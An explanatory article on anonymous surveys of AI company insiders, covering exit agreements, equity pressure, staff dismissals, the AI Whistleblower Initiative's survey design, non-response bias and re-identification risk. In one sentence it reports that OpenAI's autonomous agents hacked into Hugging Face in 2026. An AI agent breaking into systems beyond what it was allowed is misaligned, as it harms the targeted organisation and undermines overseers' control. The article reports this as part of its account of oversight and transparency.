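# Anonymous surveys of AI company insiders: methods, ethical limits and what they reveal about workplace trust

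## Why outsiders survey AI company staff, and why it is difficult

Researchers and campaigners use anonymous surveys of AI company insiders to learn what the people who build advanced AI think of the technology, their own work and their employers when their answers cannot be held against them. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor of a frontier AI company, which is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Between 2023 and 2026, academics, advocacy groups, journalists, a publicity agency and the companies themselves all collected insiders' views under some promise of secrecy, using questionnaires, interviews and an open letter that people could sign anonymously.

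The methods come from survey statistics. Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from organisational psychology, in particular *employee silence* (staff withholding concerns because speaking up seems risky or useless) and *psychological safety* (a team's shared belief that its members can speak up without being punished or humiliated).

### What insiders know

Staff work with models before anyone outside can use them. They see the results of safety tests, including results that are never published, and they see how managers decide that a model is safe enough to release. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says that some catastrophic risks could arise from a company's internal use of a model long before release, when only staff can notice them. It also says that where safety commitments are voluntary, insiders are probably the only people who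 can tell the public or a regulator whether a company is keeping them.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for whistleblower protection, gathered sixteen cases in which insiders anonymously took a concern to journalists. In one, from April 2025, OpenAI staff said that safety evaluations of flagship models had shrunk from months to days and that the tests covered earlier versions than the ones the company released. AIWI worked from public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate the cases. The cases are more useful as examples of the kinds of things insiders know than as proof of any single fact.

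A disclosure like this comes from one person or a few, so it doesn't show whether colleagues saw the same thing and drew the same conclusion. The company can always reply that the disclosure reflects only a disgruntled minority. This is why outsiders are interested in putting the same question to many people.

AI companies give some outsiders access. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would expand such access. But outside evaluators work with the company's permission and study particular systems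 and practices, not what its several thousand employees privately think.

### Why public statements may differ from private views

Some insiders speak bluntly in public. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi reproduced a post in which Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 per cent, and another in which a colleague, Tomek Korbak, said he was unhappy with much of what the company did. But everyone who might speak publicly faces several pressures not to, and those who do so anyway are unlikely to be typical.

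Confidentiality agreements cover far more than trade secrets. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, former OpenAI research engineer William Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which a rival could use to copy a system, from confidential information, which includes any non-public fact about the company. Internal discussions are therefore confidential, as are details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. Under that definition, an engineer who describes a meeting may be breaching their agreement.

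In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had given the press only one specific complaint, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. There may have been little more to tell, or the signatories' agreements may have forbidden them to say more, as the letter suggested. Readers outside the company cannot tell which explanation is right.

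Insiders also have money at stake. They take much of their pay as equity (shares or options to buy shares), which *vests*, or becomes theirs, in stages. People who leave early normally forfeit whatever has not vested. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing showed outstanding options worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June, of which $50.1 billion had vested. The remaining $48 billion or so depended on conditions that the holders had yet to meet. The filing does not break the total down by person, so an average per employee would mean little. Transformer adds that most OpenAI staff work under at-will contracts, which an employer can end without giving a cause, and that dismissal could cost them lucrative future payouts.

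Few employers train frontier models, so a researcher known as a leaker has few other places to do the same work. The law offers limited help. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that American whistleblower statutes for private employees mostly protect reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, and many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal.

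Staff also watch what happens to colleagues. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang, who called the stated reasons a pretext for punishing outspokenness or work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* observes that a company that had retaliated would have every reason to deny it, so the remaining employees cannot tell from the denial which account is true. The dismissals can make staff cautious whichever side is right.

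Employees may keep quiet out of loyalty or belief as well as fear, and someone protecting a project they believe in may stay silent even in an anonymous questionnaire. People who have raised concerns publicly have also expressed this loyalty or belief. The Right to Warn signatories began by affirming AI's potential to bring unprecedented benefits. The three dismissed researchers, in a letter quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, called themselves "immensely proud" to have been part of OpenAI while warning that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Anonymity also doesn't cancel a contract. It lowers the chance that the company will trace a breach, but a careful employee may still decline to answer.

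### The OpenAI exit papers of 2024

The best-documented example of contractual pressure is the agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign until May 2024. Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed its terms on 17 May in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. The agreement combined a non-disclosure agreement with a non-disparagement agreement, which banned former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Although non-disclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, it is unusual to put vested equity at risk, because employees regard it as pay they have already earned.

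Kokotajlo had left in April without signing. AIWI estimates that he risked equity worth about $2 million, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

A follow-up by Vox, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, showed how OpenAI pressured departing employees. The separation letter gave them 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose their vested units. In two cases the papers expired after only seven days. When one former employee asked for another week, a company representative insisted on the seven-day deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". When one person refused the first agreement and sought legal advice, OpenAI threatened instead to exclude them from future tender offers, the occasional events where holders of a private company's shares can sell them, which meant they would keep their shares but might never be able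 to sell them.

Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, and said, "I did not know this was happening and I should have" (Davies, 2024, *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked*). The leaked documents seemed hard to reconcile with that statement. His signature was on the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handled staff equity. Those papers gave OpenAI sole discretion to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and to decide who could take part in tender offers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

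On 23 May OpenAI told its former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. The company also said that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees. Vox pointed out at the time that OpenAI had not promised to keep tender offers open to people who refused to sign or who criticised the company. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price, and that the company did not expect this to change.

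In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's agreements with employees (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). Whistleblower Network News reported that one of the terms they objected to required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such disclosures. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked for copies of the revised agreements, and in October the company published its internal whistleblowing policy.

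Before the release, former staff who had signed a non-disparagement agreement would have breached it by truthfully telling a survey that they had signed. Ex-employees' silence in those years is therefore very weak evidence that they were content. AIWI, relying on a post on the forum LessWrong, says the terms had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom were publicly confirmed as released. OpenAI's message of 23 May went privately to many more than those five.

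### A small and concentrated population

Anthropic employed 5,300 people on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to its filing. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Fortune (2026). *OpenAI*, Palazzolo's organisation chart for the technology news site The Information, still showed roughly 4,500 in July. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are part of much larger corporations, so their size depends on which staff are counted as working on AI.

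Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed a petition on pacing AI development made up 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees, which implies a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. Subtracting Anthropic and OpenAI employees leaves some 4,000 to 7,500 people for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and everyone else, which may well be too low. The guess is useful only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

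Many of these people work in sales, product or administration, and far fewer must have first-hand knowledge of safety decisions. A respondent who gives their employer, team and year of joining may therefore be identifiable as one of a handful of people. The population also changes fast. More than four in five of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined after 2024, even assuming nobody had left since then, so a 2024 survey describes a largely different workforce.

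### Survey terms and the non-response formula

Every survey has a *target population*, the group its results are meant to describe. "Staff of frontier AI companies" is too vague a definition. Researchers have to decide whether contractors and former employees count, and whether an accountant at Anthropic belongs in the same group as a safety researcher.

The *sampling frame* is the list or route through which they can reach that population. Only the company has a complete list of its staff, so outsiders rely on networking sites, conference contacts, social media or friends of friends, each of which misses people. Companies may also resist. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign aimed at the company's employees.

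The *response rate* is the share of invited people who answer. If researchers post a link and ask people to pass it on, they can't calculate a response rate because nobody knows how many people received the link. The result is a *convenience sample*, made up of whoever was easy to reach and willing to take part. It can show that some staff hold a view, but it can't reliably show what percentage do.

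In an *anonymous* survey nobody, including the researcher, can tell who gave an answer, while in a *confidential* one the researcher knows or could find out, and promises not to tell. Anonymity protects respondents better, but it makes it harder to check that they work at the company, stop one person answering twice, or send reminders only to those who have not replied. A confidential survey allows all of this, but respondents depend on the researcher's honesty, security and ability to withstand legal demands.

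Even with a perfect frame, some people will not answer. The error this causes, non-response bias, follows a simple formula:

**bias = (share not answering) × (average among answerers − average among non-answerers)**

The true average for everyone invited is the answerers' average weighted by their share of the group, plus the non-answerers' average weighted by theirs. The researcher sees only the answerers' average, and subtracting the true average from it gives the formula.

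Suppose researchers ask all 1,000 technical staff at a company whether they distrust its leadership on safety. One hundred answer, and 60 of them say yes, so the published figure is 60 per cent. If only 30 per cent of the 900 who did not answer would have said yes, the true figure is 33 per cent (60 plus 270, out of 1,000), and the published figure is 27 percentage points too high. The conventional margin of error for 100 respondents, about 10 points either way, does not account for this bias because it assumes the 100 were drawn at random.

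The bias can also run the other way. If fear kept the most distrustful staff from answering, 80 per cent of the non-respondents might have said yes. The bias is then 0.9 × (60 − 80) = −18 points and the true figure is 78 per cent. Either bias is plausible at an AI company, where staff with a grievance have a motive to answer but may stay silent to protect unvested equity. Without any assumption about the 900 non-respondents, the true figure could lie anywhere from 6 to 96 per cent.

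A higher response rate reduces the bias. At 50 per cent, the 30-point gap between respondents and non-respondents would produce a bias of 15 points instead of 27. But a low response rate causes no bias if the two groups think alike, so researchers most need to estimate the gap between them. One way is to compare respondents' teams and seniority with those of the whole staff, but this requires collecting details that an employer might use to identify them.

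### Three kinds of question

How much these errors matter depends on the survey's questions. Some are about beliefs, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe or how soon it will match human researchers. Balesni's estimate of more than 10 per cent is one such belief. Insiders may have better information than outside experts, but their answers are still opinions about the future, and a percentage calculated from them is only as reliable as the sample.

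Outsiders can ask staff what they have seen at work, such as whether managers shortened a test, or whether anyone raised a concern and what happened next. Even in a convenience sample, one accurate report can establish that an event took place if someone can corroborate it. Counting reports is a less reliable way to measure how common such events are, because ten respondents may all be describing the same meeting. Confidentiality agreements also apply most directly to these questions.

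Trust in an employer covers whether staff expect managers to listen to a warning, act on it and not retaliate against the person who gave it. Only staff can report their own trust, and those who trust the company least have the most reason to doubt a promise of anonymity, especially if the company runs the survey.

A question such as "Is your company developing AI responsibly?" mixes all three. A respondent might say no because they are alarmed by the technology in general, because the company skipped a test, or because they distrust the chief executive. One person's answers on these points can also differ widely. Korbak's post criticized the company's conduct but went on, "I am very happy that I'm allowed to say" so, which showed confidence in the company's tolerance of dissent. A single rating of the employer would have hidden either the criticism or the confidence.

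## The AI Whistleblower Initiative's anonymous survey of frontier company staff

In its 2026 survey, AIWI asks staff at six frontier AI companies the same questions and promises that nobody, including AIWI, will know who answered. AIWI began in early 2024 as OAISIS. Two former tech entrepreneurs, Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, lead it. Its host is Whistleblower Netzwerk e.V., a long-established organisation that supports whistleblowers. AIWI works mostly with individuals. Staff who are unsure whether something they have seen is cause for concern can anonymously ask independent experts through its Third Opinion service, and AIWI also helps people find lawyers and money for legal costs.

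### How the survey works

AIWI developed the questionnaire with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved its structure and questions. Ethics boards review how a study treats its participants, including whether they understand what they are agreeing to, so the approval isn't evidence that the sample or any conclusions AIWI may draw from it are sound. The survey page names no Coventry researcher. Dimitrios Kafteranis of Coventry supports AIWI's *AI Companies*, a 2025 open call for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. If Kafteranis also worked on the survey, Coventry's contribution came at least partly from someone who supports AIWI's cause.

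Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. AIWI does not mention contractors or former staff, though it included both in its 2025 interviews. The core survey takes about five minutes and an optional extension another ten. The questions cover which concerns staff might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and which disclosure channels exist. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, though AIWI tells them that more detail will give a more accurate picture.

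AIWI asks people to use a personal device on a private network, and offers a QR code so that someone reading the page at work can switch to their own phone. Encryption hides the answers from an employer, but a company that manages a laptop or runs the office network can often still see which sites staff open.

Respondents may leave contact details, which AIWI says it stores separately from the answers. They can also book an interview, held over an encrypted video service, and AIWI suggests using an email alias to do so. One suggestion is to add "+survey" to a Gmail or Proton username, which leaves the username visible. Another is Apple's Hide My Email, which is much stronger because it generates a random address. The questionnaire could be anonymous, but the interview is at best confidential, since the interviewer hears the person's voice and account of events.

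AIWI promises a public report and says it will also use the findings for its own strategy. It had apparently published no results by 6 December 2026, so for now outsiders can judge only the survey's design and AIWI's earlier work.

### What insiders told AIWI in 2025

AIWI had already questioned insiders the year before. It released some of their answers on 30 July 2025 with the campaign announced in *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). In interviews with current and former staff and contractors, AIWI found that a large share did not know about, or did not understand, their company's internal system for reporting concerns. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on it. If that is right, some staff may have skipped the training to avoid being noticed.

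AIWI also ran an anonymous questionnaire in 2025 and quoted two of the answers. One respondent felt poorly informed about the company's whistleblowing procedures and wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

Koch gave figures from the survey in August 2025 on *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, had donated to AIWI and volunteered for it. About 55 per cent of respondents did not know about a whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have. Over 90 per cent could not name any whistleblower support organisation. About half had little confidence in their ability to judge how serious a risk was, and none was confident that the government would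 understand or act on a concern. According to the episode notes, every insider surveyed wanted companies to publish their policies.

Koch did not say how many people had answered. The published percentages are possible with as few as 11 respondents, since six of 11 rounds to 55 per cent and ten of 11 is "over 90 per cent". The true number may well have been larger.

Even a unanimous answer proves little in a group of eleven. If 24 per cent of all staff trusted the government to act, a random sample of eleven would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.76¹¹) of including none of them. With 100 random respondents, unanimity would be strong evidence that fewer than about 3 per cent of staff disagreed. AIWI's respondents were also not a random sample. AIWI sent links through its own network and directly to people it could reach, then issued a public call that was still open when the podcast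 came out.

Koch's figure describes only the people who answered the survey, though Labenz's introduction presented it as showing that most frontier lab insiders do not know whether their company has a policy. The figure also predates some changes. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company that had published its policy. Transformer reported later that year that Anthropic was about to publish its own, which may have made Anthropic's staff more aware of it.

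Koch described several of the quotations as "rephrased", including the one about subtle consequences, which the campaign page prints in quotation marks as a survey answer. Rephrasing protects respondents from an employer who might search staff messages for a distinctive phrase. But it gives readers only the gist of an answer, in words that may be partly AIWI's, so they should not infer much from the choice of a word such as "overt".

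### Four checks on who is answering

An anonymous survey with a public web page will attract some people who do not work at the companies. AIWI lists four ways to identify them.

AIWI calls the first "verified entry points", meaning that how it recruits people gives an early indication of whether they work where they claim to, but it doesn't explain the method. In 2025 Koch described giving each company its own survey link. If AIWI passes a link only to people it knows at Anthropic, most of those who use it probably work there. This keeps strangers out only until somebody forwards the link. The 2026 survey page is also open to everyone and has a button that starts the questionnaire, so visitors can start it without coming through a vetted route.

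Company-specific links would also reduce respondents' privacy. AIWI assures respondents that they need not disclose their employer, but such a link would reveal it. A link made for one person could identify that person. The *Quick start guide* for LimeSurvey, the tool AIWI uses, describes an anonymising setting that prevents organisers from matching invitations to answers. San José State University's *Anonymizing Responses in Qualtrics* describes a similar setting in Qualtrics, a rival tool, that still lets organisers see which invited people responded, but not their answers. In a survey about whistleblowing, even a list of respondents would be sensitive.

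AIWI also monitors how people complete the survey, including "inconsistent navigation patterns". This should catch automated scripts and people who click through in thirty seconds, but a patient impostor would pass. Genuine staff may look suspicious, because AIWI has told them that they may skip any question and should change devices if they are at work. Someone following these instructions might open the survey, leave, return on a phone and answer a third of the questions.

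The most industry-specific check is a set of questions about details that only someone working inside these organisations should know. These questions should screen out members of the public, but former employees, contractors and well-briefed journalists may also know the answers, and new recruits may not. AIWI has to know the right answers and keep them up to date as the companies reorganise. The questions are optional, like the rest of the survey, so AIWI must also decide how to treat otherwise plausible respondents who skip them.

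Answering the question may also create a legal problem for employees, because details that an impostor can't look up may be confidential. A cautious employee would skip the question, and AIWI's filter might then remove people who take confidentiality agreements seriously. Cryptographic membership checks can avoid this problem by proving that someone belongs to a group without revealing which member they are.

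Finally, AIWI will check the data for contradictory answers that suggest bad faith and remove them. This will miss people who lie consistently. It can also remove honest people with unusual jobs or mixed experiences, such as an employee who trusts their own manager but not the company's reporting channel. The risk is greatest if AIWI sets the rules for removal after seeing the results. If it set them beforehand and published the number of responses removed, along with the results with and without them, readers could see how much the removals mattered.

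How well the checks work together depends on how many outsiders take the survey. Suppose 100 employees and 100 outsiders complete it, and the checks keep 90 of the employees and 10 of the outsiders. Outsiders then make up 10 per cent of the final sample. If the link spreads on social media and 500 outsiders complete the survey, the same checks keep 50 of them, and their share rises to 36 per cent.

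Even if AIWI catches every outsider, one person could answer twice from two devices, and without cookies or internet addresses AIWI has little means of telling. A member of a company's security or communications team would also pass all four checks, whatever their reason for answering, because they are a genuine employee.

### Whether the survey collects metadata

Near the top of its survey page, AIWI promises "No IP tracking, no cookies, no metadata collection". Further down, it explains the completion check by saying "We monitor metadata on survey completion", which contradicts the promise if read literally. Metadata here means information about a response other than the answers, such as when it began and how long each page took.

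The most charitable reading is that the promise covers only identifying metadata and the check uses only other metadata. Elsewhere on the page, AIWI promises more narrowly that it does not track IP addresses "or other identifiable information". LimeSurvey's *Notifications and data* lists separate settings for the date stamp, the respondent's IP address, the address of the page they came from and the time spent on each page, so AIWI could record the timings without the other three.

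AIWI might instead be looking only at totals, such as the share of visitors who give up on page three. That would almost fully keep the promise, but AIWI could not use totals to identify which responses to discard, so the check would do little. Different people may also have written the two passages, and one of them may be wrong, but respondents cannot tell which explanation is correct.

The difference matters because times can identify people. If an employer's network log showed one laptop connecting to the survey site at 14:07 and leaving at 14:13, and the company obtained the survey data with date stamps, it could look for a six-minute response beginning at 14:07. The separate store of contact details would be vulnerable in a similar way if both lists kept their times, or even just their order of arrival, since someone holding both could match the entries.

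Companies have the means to do this kind of matching. The cases AIWI collected from public sources include a February 2026 account of OpenAI's security team using a special version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages, email and documents, to work out which employees had access to information that appeared in news articles. Survey answers contain fewer clues than a leaked story, but timings would add one.

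AIWI could clear this up by publishing its LimeSurvey settings. LimeSurvey locks all four once a survey is live, so a statement made at any point during the survey would hold for every response. AIWI would also need to say what happens to any visit logs on the web server, which can keep them regardless of what the questionnaire stores.

### The pledge not to rank companies

AIWI tells respondents that it does not compare or rank companies, and that making an employer look better or worse will therefore neither help nor hurt it. The pledge is meant to remove a motive for distorting answers. Without it, loyal staff might rate their company too favorably, staff at a rival might try to make it look worse, and a company could encourage supportive employees to take part. Any of these could matter in a survey where a few dozen responses may decide the result.

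Combining the companies' results means that nobody outside AIWI can find out where the problems are, and the combined figure may not describe any one company. Suppose 20 per cent of respondents at company A and 80 per cent at company B fear retaliation. If 40 people answer from A and 10 from B, the combined figure is 32 per cent. If 10 answer from A and 40 from B, it is 68 per cent, although the rate within each company is the same. The combined figure would therefore depend largely on where AIWI had the most contacts.

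Without ranking companies, AIWI could reduce the problem by publishing the number of responses from each one or weighting answers to reflect the size of each workforce. Both require knowing where respondents work, which they may decline to say.

Some staff will also doubt the pledge. AIWI's open call includes a table rating OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, DeepMind and Mistral on how much they disclose about their whistleblowing systems. The ratings use public documents, so they don't break a promise about survey answers, but the same organisation is still comparing companies by name. On the podcast, Koch said that whistleblowing training or awareness seemed to differ somewhat between companies, and declined to name the one whose staff were unsure whether they could take a concern to the board. That suggests AIWI looks at differences between companies and keeps them private.

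*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) criticised OpenAI by name after the dismissals of that autumn: "We don't take OpenAI's word because OpenAI's actions keep contradicting its words." An OpenAI employee who likes the company could read that and reasonably wonder whether their survey answers might support the next such article, even with the company's name removed.

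### Who answers a whistleblower group

AIWI's name and purpose affect who takes part. People who have had a concern are more likely to find a survey on speaking up relevant, while people who think of whistleblowing as disloyal may close the page. Both tendencies would make the results overstate how many staff have hesitated to raise a concern.

AIWI's sponsorship could also deter the people it most wants to hear from. One company has already sent AIWI a legal letter over a campaign aimed at its staff, and an employee with a current concern may not want any record of contact with the group. If enough such employees stayed away, the results would instead understate the problem.

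In the 2025 survey, over 90 per cent of respondents could not name a support organisation. This suggests that most were not already clients or close contacts of AIWI, though they had still chosen to answer a survey about whistleblowing.

AIWI also has an interest in the findings, because evidence that staff do not know where to turn supports the case for its services. Sayidali and colleagues, including Koch, had already written in August 2026 that AI employees "are telling us that they cannot speak freely", which is close to the question the survey is meant to answer. The findings could still be true, and a group known for protecting sources may get franker answers than an employer would. The bias is likely to be smaller for questions of knowledge, such as whether someone has had training on the reporting policy, than for questions about fear or trust. Publishing the full questionnaire and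 having Coventry do the analysis would help readers judge the remaining bias.

### How a few job details can identify someone

Removing names does not make a survey anonymous if the remaining details describe only one person. At a company with 1,500 technical staff, a survey might ask for function (six options), length of service (four), office (three) and grade (four). That gives 6 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 288 possible combinations, with an average of about five people in each.

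Some staff are easier to identify than the average suggests. If staff were scattered across the cells at random, about eight cells would hold exactly one person, but real companies are much more uneven. Suppose the functions contain 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4 per cent of staff, the offices 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and the grades 40, 35, 20 and 5 per cent. Suppose also that half the staff have been there less than a year, with 30, 15 and 5 per cent in the longer tenure bands. If these characteristics are unrelated to each other, around 50 of the 1,500 people would be alone in their cell.

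Those 50 tend to be senior, long-serving, based in a small office or part of a small function, as safety teams often are. In the example, the smallest function has 60 people, six of whom work in the smallest office, and about one of those six will have been there long enough to fall into the third service band. Answers about function, office and length of service can therefore be enough to identify one person, who may have seen a good deal.

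To use this, a person would need to compare the individual responses, or a very detailed table, with a staff list. The employer has the list, and outsiders can assemble a rougher one from professional networking sites. Being the only employee in a cell proves that a person took part only if the survey has a response from that cell.

An employer can learn what people think without identifying any single response. If all five people in a cell answer and say they distrust the leadership, the company knows each person's view. Larger cells offer less protection when everyone in them agrees, as AIWI's 2025 respondents did about the government.

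### Minimum cell sizes and coarser categories

Researchers usually protect respondents in published results by setting a *minimum cell size*, the fewest responses a figure can be based on. The survey tool covered by easy-feedback's *Topic* hides results until at least three people have answered, and customers can raise that threshold but not lower it. Three is a low minimum, because two respondents who tell each other their answers can work out the third person's from the total. AIWI states no minimum on its survey page.

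The rule also fails if readers can work out a hidden figure by subtraction. Suppose a report shows that 7 of the 12 respondents on a safety team distrust the company's reporting channel, and that 5 of the 10 in the San Francisco office do. It hides the London figure because only two people there replied. Subtracting the San Francisco figures from the team totals reveals that both Londoners distrust the channel. The researcher must also hide a second figure or leave out the split by office.

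A minimum cell size protects only what the researcher publishes. Anyone who gets hold of the full set of responses can still see every combination. Asking for less is safer. With three broad functions, two lengths of service, and no questions on office or grade, the company of 1,500 has six cells averaging 250 people each.

The survey would lose little useful detail this way. If a tenth of the staff answered, the 288-cell version would have 150 responses, or about one for every two cells, and almost no cell would reach even a threshold of three. The six-cell version would average 25 responses per cell. Merging categories does lose useful information when it combines a group with distinctive views with a larger one. Putting 60 safety researchers in with several hundred product engineers would hide any difference between them, so a survey about safety concerns might keep those groups separate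 and drop length of service instead.

These rules don't cover written answers. A comment that mentions a cancelled test and a meeting in March may narrow the possible authors to four people, no matter which boxes the writer left blank. Rephrasing the comment disguises the writer's style, but the details can still identify them. AIWI would have to remove those details too, though they are often what makes a comment useful.

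## A publicity agency's poll: "82% of AI workers stay quiet on safety"

AIWI has explained how its 2026 survey works but has not yet published any results. Readers of the Movchan Agency's poll got striking results but very little information about its method. Movchan is a British public relations firm that pitches stories about technology start-ups to journalists.

Mousicos (2026) reported the figures for the news site Tech.co on 26 October, in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*. In the poll, 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54 per cent said it had happened more than once. Their reasons included fear of being blacklisted in the industry (42 per cent) and fear of losing equity or vesting (40 per cent). Nearly one in four thought their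 company overstated what its AI could do, and 72 per cent said they would personally support a pause in advancing AI capabilities.

### What is missing from the figures

Mousicos gives these percentages without saying how many people answered, how the agency recruited them, how it checked that they qualified, exactly what it asked, or what it meant by "AI worker", all of which a reader needs to judge the figures. The article links to a post on the agency's blog, where such details belong. The link describes the respondents as "the people building AI". That sounds like engineers and researchers, but the agency could also have counted sales staff at a start-up that resells a chatbot, and the percentages would not show it.

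Other pollsters have defined AI workers quite differently. Blind, an anonymous app for professionals, polled 1,552 India-based workers in July 2026 and grouped them by function, counting those in AI and machine learning roles as AI workers, according to Mint's *More than half of India's AI workers expect layoffs soon*. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, as Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported. A machine learning engineer who has never contributed to a paper would count as an AI worker in Blind's poll but would be left out of Cybernews's.

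It is also unclear what group each Movchan percentage refers to. If the 42 per cent who feared blacklisting are a share of the silent respondents, they make up about 34 per cent of all respondents. If they are a share of everyone, they make up just over half of those who kept quiet. The 42 and 40 per cent figures add up to exactly 82, which fits the second reading if every silent respondent picked one of two reasons, though this may be a coincidence.

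The five percentages are weak evidence that the sample was as small as 50. If all five are shares of everyone who answered, 50 is the smallest sample that could produce them, with 41 people silent at least once, 27 more than once, 21 worried about blacklisting, 20 worried about equity and 36 in favour of a pause. All five percentages are even, as they must be in a sample of 50, but five percentages from a much larger sample would also all be even about one time in 32. If the sample was 50 people drawn at random, the margin of error on the 82 per cent would be about 11 points either way.

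### The agency's record

Three months before the poll appeared, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, revealed that Movchan had been pitching stories through made-up publicists. One of them, "June Barton", wrote to promote a wellness app on behalf of a firm called VectorGuideHQ. Barton's portrait had the watermark of a face-generating website, and VectorGuideHQ's web address led to Movchan's site.

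The agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, confirmed that 15 names were invented and said the practice was meant to be temporary, according to *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026), a summary by PRSA, an American professional body for public relations. Clients said they had not known. Movchan said the agency's own email domain had developed problems "a few months ago", so it bought replacement accounts that came with names and pictures. Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) cast doubt on that timing because a freelance journalist, Ellen Chang, had found one of the pitches from the previous October. The same article noted that the agency had sent plenty of genuine pitches over the years. Movchan promised that the practice would not happen again.

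When a poll is published without its method, readers have to trust the pollster, and this agency had recently misled journalists about who was writing to them. None of this is evidence that it invented the poll.

Publicity firms also have a commercial reason to run surveys. Sterling PR's *The Most Underused Tool in PR?* (2026) tells clients that one survey can supply six months or more of media coverage and marketing material. Everything-PR, a trade site, advises agencies to look for a finding that fits in one sentence, as the 82 per cent figure does, and adds that a stated sample and method make a survey citable.

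The second is not hard to meet. Channel V Media, another publicity firm, explained in one paragraph that a 2026 report was based on a survey of 250 full-time marketing executives, drawn from the Dynata research panel and screened for decision-making authority. It also noted that some columns add up to more than 100 per cent because respondents could choose three answers. A similar note would clarify what Movchan's 42 and 40 per cent mean.

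### Three concerns and a reason in one question

The main question would be hard to interpret even if the sample were perfect. Going by Mousicos's paraphrase, respondents would answer yes if they had kept quiet about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy. Survey designers call this a double-barrelled question. An engineer who knew that the accuracy figure in a sales rehearsal was inflated and said nothing would answer yes, and so would a researcher who said nothing when a manager cancelled a test for dangerous capabilities. The share of respondents who had kept quiet about safety in particular could be anything from zero to the 82 per cent reported in the headline.

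The question also includes a reason for the silence, that speaking felt risky. People also say nothing in meetings because a colleague has already made the point, because time is short, or because they expect nothing to change. Research on employee silence treats this last reason, futility, as distinct from fear. A respondent who kept quiet out of futility had to either answer no or agree to a motive they did not have. The follow-up question about reasons went only to people who had already said that speaking felt risky, so the answers can rank the risks but cannot show how fear compares with other causes of silence.

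The 18 per cent who answered no are also a mixed group. Some will have spoken up, and others will never have had a concern to raise. The more useful figure is the share of people with a safety concern who kept it to themselves. Finding it requires asking at least whether respondents have had such a concern and what they did about it. Interviewers can separate these groups during the conversation, as researchers in Manchester did, but a questionnaire has to be designed in advance to do so.

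Mousicos also mentions no limit on how far back respondents should think. If someone has a one in five chance each year of staying quiet to protect their career, there is an 83 per cent chance that they will do so at least once in eight years. A poll of experienced staff could therefore reach 82 per cent even if only one in five of them stayed quiet in any given year. A person who kept quiet in a meeting but emailed the manager an hour later would still count as silent.

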